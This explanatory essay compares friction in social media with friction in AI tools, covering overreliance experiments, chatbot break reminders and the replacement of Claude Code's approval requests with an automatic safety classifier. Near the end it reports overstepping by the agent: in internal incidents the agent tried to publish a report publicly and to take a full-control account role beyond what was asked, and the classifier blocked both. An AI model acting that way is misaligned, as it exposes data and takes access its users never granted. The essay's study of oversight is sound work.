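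One argument for the comparison is that people often misjudge headlines too, yet accuracy prompts still improved what they shared on average. Designers can also make an AI's answer easier to judge. The law students gained most on questions such as when the debtor last made a payment, where they could quickly check a quoted passage instead of searching the file. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for other tasks in which checking an answer is faster than finding one.

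Checking an AI answer works when the evidence settles the question. The maze explanations did settle it, because every wrong path visibly broke a rule. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations are less complete, and that some questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, have no agreed answer to check against. The sharing research is little help in such cases, because its best results come from claims that people can recognise as false once they think about them.

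### When the goal is less use

Designers of tools that discourage scrolling usually count it as a success when people close the app. The same measure would be misleading for the law students, who would have worked more slowly and made more mistakes if an obstacle had driven them away from their assistant.

Chen and Gero faced this difference when they adapted earlier frictions for chatbots. They tried randomly mixing capital and small letters, making the text shake, and replacing some nouns with symbols. All three slowed people down, but they also made the replies hard to read and use, so Chen and Gero dropped them. In their view, friction is productive if it directs effort toward the task, the user's own reasoning or the content of the reply. An app blocker doesn't have to meet that standard, since its users may want an unpleasant feed.

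The scrolling research does, however, apply almost directly to long chatbot sessions. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users reminders during long sessions, suggesting a break. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for companionship or emotional support. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI.

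Such a reminder is about how long someone has been talking to the chatbot and whether they meant to, much like a prompt that interrupts someone scrolling through a feed. A fair test would measure how many people stop, how soon they come back and whether they are glad they stopped. It would not measure overreliance, because the reminder has nothing to do with whether the chatbot's last answer was right.

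With one sec, an easy way to back out did more than an invitation to reflect. If chatbots are similar, these reminders will do little as a line of text suggesting a break, and more as a screen that pauses the conversation and makes leaving the easiest next step. But one sec interrupts people before they open an app, whereas a first reminder after three hours comes too late to prevent a teenager's first three hours of use. On the other hand, a reminder that comes so rarely gives users less practice at dismissing it than Facebook's pop-up did.

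There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect with AI. People choose to install one sec, but a company or a legislature imposes a break reminder on everyone, including a student who has nearly finished an essay. Leaving a companion chatbot may also feel like leaving someone in the middle of a conversation, unlike closing a feed.

A defender of the comparison could go further and argue that the two technologies don't differ in purpose. People scroll to find useful news, and they also ask chatbots for things they could easily have thought of themselves. If relying on complete answers makes people give up more easily when working alone, as one experiment found, then students may benefit from using AI less even when every answer is right. This is a fair point, and it means designers can't infer the goal from the technology. They have to know what the user is trying to do, because the same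 chatbot may serve both the essay writer and the lonely teenager.

### Who pays for the mistake

A false post mainly harms the people who read it. The person who shares it may even gain likes or standing with friends, while friction takes up that person's time for the benefit of strangers. By contrast, someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI often bears the consequences, as when they follow a bad recipe and end up with a bad meal.

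In the formula for checking, *B* is the value of a right answer to the person doing the checking. The cook gets roughly all of that value, so choosing not to check is probably reasonable and an imposed pause is hard to justify. For someone sharing a post, *B* leaves out the harm to readers, so people check less than would be best for everyone. This gives a platform a reason to add friction even if its users don't want it.

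The distinction doesn't hold when someone uses an AI to decide about another person. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles County had ruled for the creditor by default. About 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and in 10% the court should have reduced the amount. Debtors may lose part of their wages as a result, and they are rarely there to object, since only 6% of defendants in that court's debt collection cases respond. Court attorneys have an average of four minutes per case, and if they skip a check to save time, someone else may have to pay the debt.

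In these decisions, as in sharing, one person makes the effort and another bears the harm, so the comparison is strongest here. When a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, the patient is in the same position as the debtor. Raising the stakes for the person who decides might work as well as friction, because the maze participants overrelied less when they had more to lose from mistakes. For example, a hospital could review a sample of AI-assisted diagnoses and discuss the mistakes with the doctors who accepted them.

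But friction can also hurt the third party. In 18 of the reviews, the creditor had asked for more money than its original complaint allowed. Students working alone caught 11 of these, and students with the assistant caught 17. A debtor in one of the six cases that make up the difference would have been better off if the reviewer had followed the AI. Pauses also use time that court attorneys need for reading. They have four minutes for a case, and a 30-second pause before each of seven recommendations would leave them 30 seconds to read the file. A pause that showed the cited passage would waste less time, but a court with this caseload could still use one on only a few recommendations.

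Friction can cost both social networks and AI companies money, but for different reasons. A social network earns money from attention, and when a user decides not to share a post, other users have one less post to look at. After about two months, Twitter withdrew its invitation to add a comment. AI companies earn money mostly from subscriptions and usage fees, so an obstacle costs them money if people cancel or ask fewer questions. Visitors to the French comparison website asked fewer questions when answers were slow.

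Some AI products involve larger sums. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by writing software and running commands for the user. It used to ask for approval before many of those steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that among business customers, developers who used a mode without these requests submitted about 25% more code changes. Those developers chose the mode, so they may have been more productive already, and more changes aren't necessarily better ones. Still, a company that pays for a coding agent has a reason to want the interruptions gone, and Anthropic benefits when its agent can work for hours unattended.

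Some buyers of AI tools have a commercial reason to want friction and the power to require it. The readers harmed by a false post aren't the platform's paying customers and can't ask it for an extra step. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, however, may have to answer for its doctors' mistakes, and can make a commit-first design a condition of the purchase. Consumer chatbots face much the same commercial pressure as social media, because the user is the customer and can leave. Their makers are likely to add friction mainly in response to the law or public criticism.

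### A headline, a draft and a command

Most sharing experiments ask people to judge a headline, which makes one claim in a dozen words. An AI's output can be far longer. Suppose a chatbot writes a report with 60 factual claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and that its mistakes are unrelated. The chance that the whole report is correct is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

so about seven reports in ten contain at least one mistake, although almost every sentence is true. A pause before the user accepts the report would have to cover 60 separate judgments. At 20 seconds each, they would take 20 minutes. "Accept" and "reject" also stop being useful categories, since the sensible response is to keep most of the report and correct the rest. A conversation is harder still, because it may never reach a point at which the user accepts anything.

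Research on sharing partly addresses this problem. Users often read only the headline of a long article, so Twitter prompted them to open the article before sharing it. A chatbot could similarly ask a user to open the source of one important claim before copying a report, though users can open a source without evaluating it.

Approving an AI agent's request is much more like sharing a post. Each request concerns one short item and takes one click, and a user may see dozens in a day. The user can also refuse, and then the command doesn't run and usually no harm is done. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, Claude Code asked users before running commands or changing files. These requests were friction in the strict sense, and users encountered them far more often than participants encountered friction in any of the experiments on AI advice.

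In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of these requests but only 61% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. The 97% rate doesn't by itself prove overreliance, because most commands are harmless and approving them is correct. Users may also reject a flawless plan after changing their mind about what to build, so the 61% rate doesn't prove that they review plans well. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people often missed errors planted in an AI's plan.

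Anthropic measured the mistakes directly in a controlled test. It paid 1,053 testers, recruited through a research company, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

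Anthropic also tested an automatic classifier on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it allowed. Adding human approval for every command would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. In August, Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscriptions. This replaced the friction of approving each action with an automatic check that adds no step for the user.

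The results suit Anthropic, which wants its agent to run without interruption, and the test may have made people look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own code or computers, so a disaster wouldn't have hurt them. Anthropic's data from real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own mode and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest.

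All this is good evidence for someone who thinks the comparison holds. Facebook's users had already got used to its pop-up, and here refusals fell by about two thirds. A designer who had read the Facebook results would have expected trouble from a request that appears dozens of times a day. But the lesson that carries over in this case is a warning about repetition, which doesn't support premise 4.

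The same figures help show whether people accept AI output from habit or by choice. A falling refusal rate is consistent with both. Clicking "approve" may have become automatic, or 50 harmless requests may have convinced people that reading the next one wasn't worth the effort. But many users also made a deliberate decision to avoid the requests. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule in a settings file to approve certain commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped the requests altogether.

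Some users also decide when to keep checking each action. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer, Kai, says he uses the classifier for all of his own coding because he doesn't want to click "approve" all day. When Claude Code reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to checking each action. This is one person's report in a company's promotional material, but it matches what the choice account predicts when a mistake would affect other people.

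Checking a few important actions may also work better than checking all of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude Code's actions themselves when the agent changes critical systems. In one test, people missed 86% of the dangerous commands, but they had to approve a stream of mostly routine requests. Someone who sees three requests a week, each with a stated reason for concern, might review them properly. Nobody has yet shown that they would, and even early in a session the testers caught only 17% of the dangerous commands.

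Some dangerous commands are also hard to recognise without knowing their context. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public website. In another, someone asked for permission to read billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. The classifier stopped both. To recognise the danger, a user would have had to know that the website was public or what the role allowed, and requiring an extra click would not have given them that information.

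### Field data and simulated AI

Researchers have studied friction on sharing and scrolling in everyday use, sometimes for weeks. By contrast, the meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the maze studies about 20. In both, researchers had written the AI's answers in advance.

Researchers who simulate an AI can choose when it is wrong, but they have to make it wrong often. Participants in the meal experiment saw three mistakes in 12 questions. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, they would need about 300 questions to see that many. Frequent mistakes probably keep people alert. Without forcing, participants in the meal experiment followed 64% of the wrong suggestions. The coding testers, who saw a single dangerous command among many harmless ones, approved it in 86% of cases. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but if rare mistakes are harder to catch, laboratory experiments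 make people look more careful than they would be at work.

These studies may also miss how an obstacle's effect changes over time. A 15-minute session can't show whether a doctor still reads the evidence after the thousandth pause. The maze studies were even further from real use because, to keep people's opinion of the AI from changing, they didn't tell them during the main task whether their answers were right. In a real job, people discover some mistakes and adjust.

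The law students worked under more realistic conditions, with real case files, a real AI system and 80 minutes of training. But they had ten minutes per case, while court attorneys average four, and a checklist that the court doesn't normally use. Worledge and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept that would justify a more realistic trial. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare MAI-DxO's assessments of patients with those of physicians. As described, the study would test the system's accuracy outside simulated cases, but not how an obstacle affects the physicians who use it.

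The contrast with social media is easy to exaggerate. Nearly all the evidence that accuracy prompts improve discernment comes from surveys. The platforms chose which field data to publish, just as Anthropic did, and those data rarely show which posts were true. Experiments on AI advice, by contrast, can count every wrong answer that people accept and every right one that they reject, but only over a short time and in an artificial setting.

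Researchers could combine the two. To find out which debt judgments were sound, Worledge and colleagues had at least three law students independently check each file against detailed instructions, at about 14 minutes per check, and took the majority view. A court that adopted an AI assistant could require a pause on a random half of its cases and have outsiders check a sample from each half in the same way. The court could then estimate how often staff accepted the assistant's mistakes and rejected its good advice when they had a normal caseload and months of practice.
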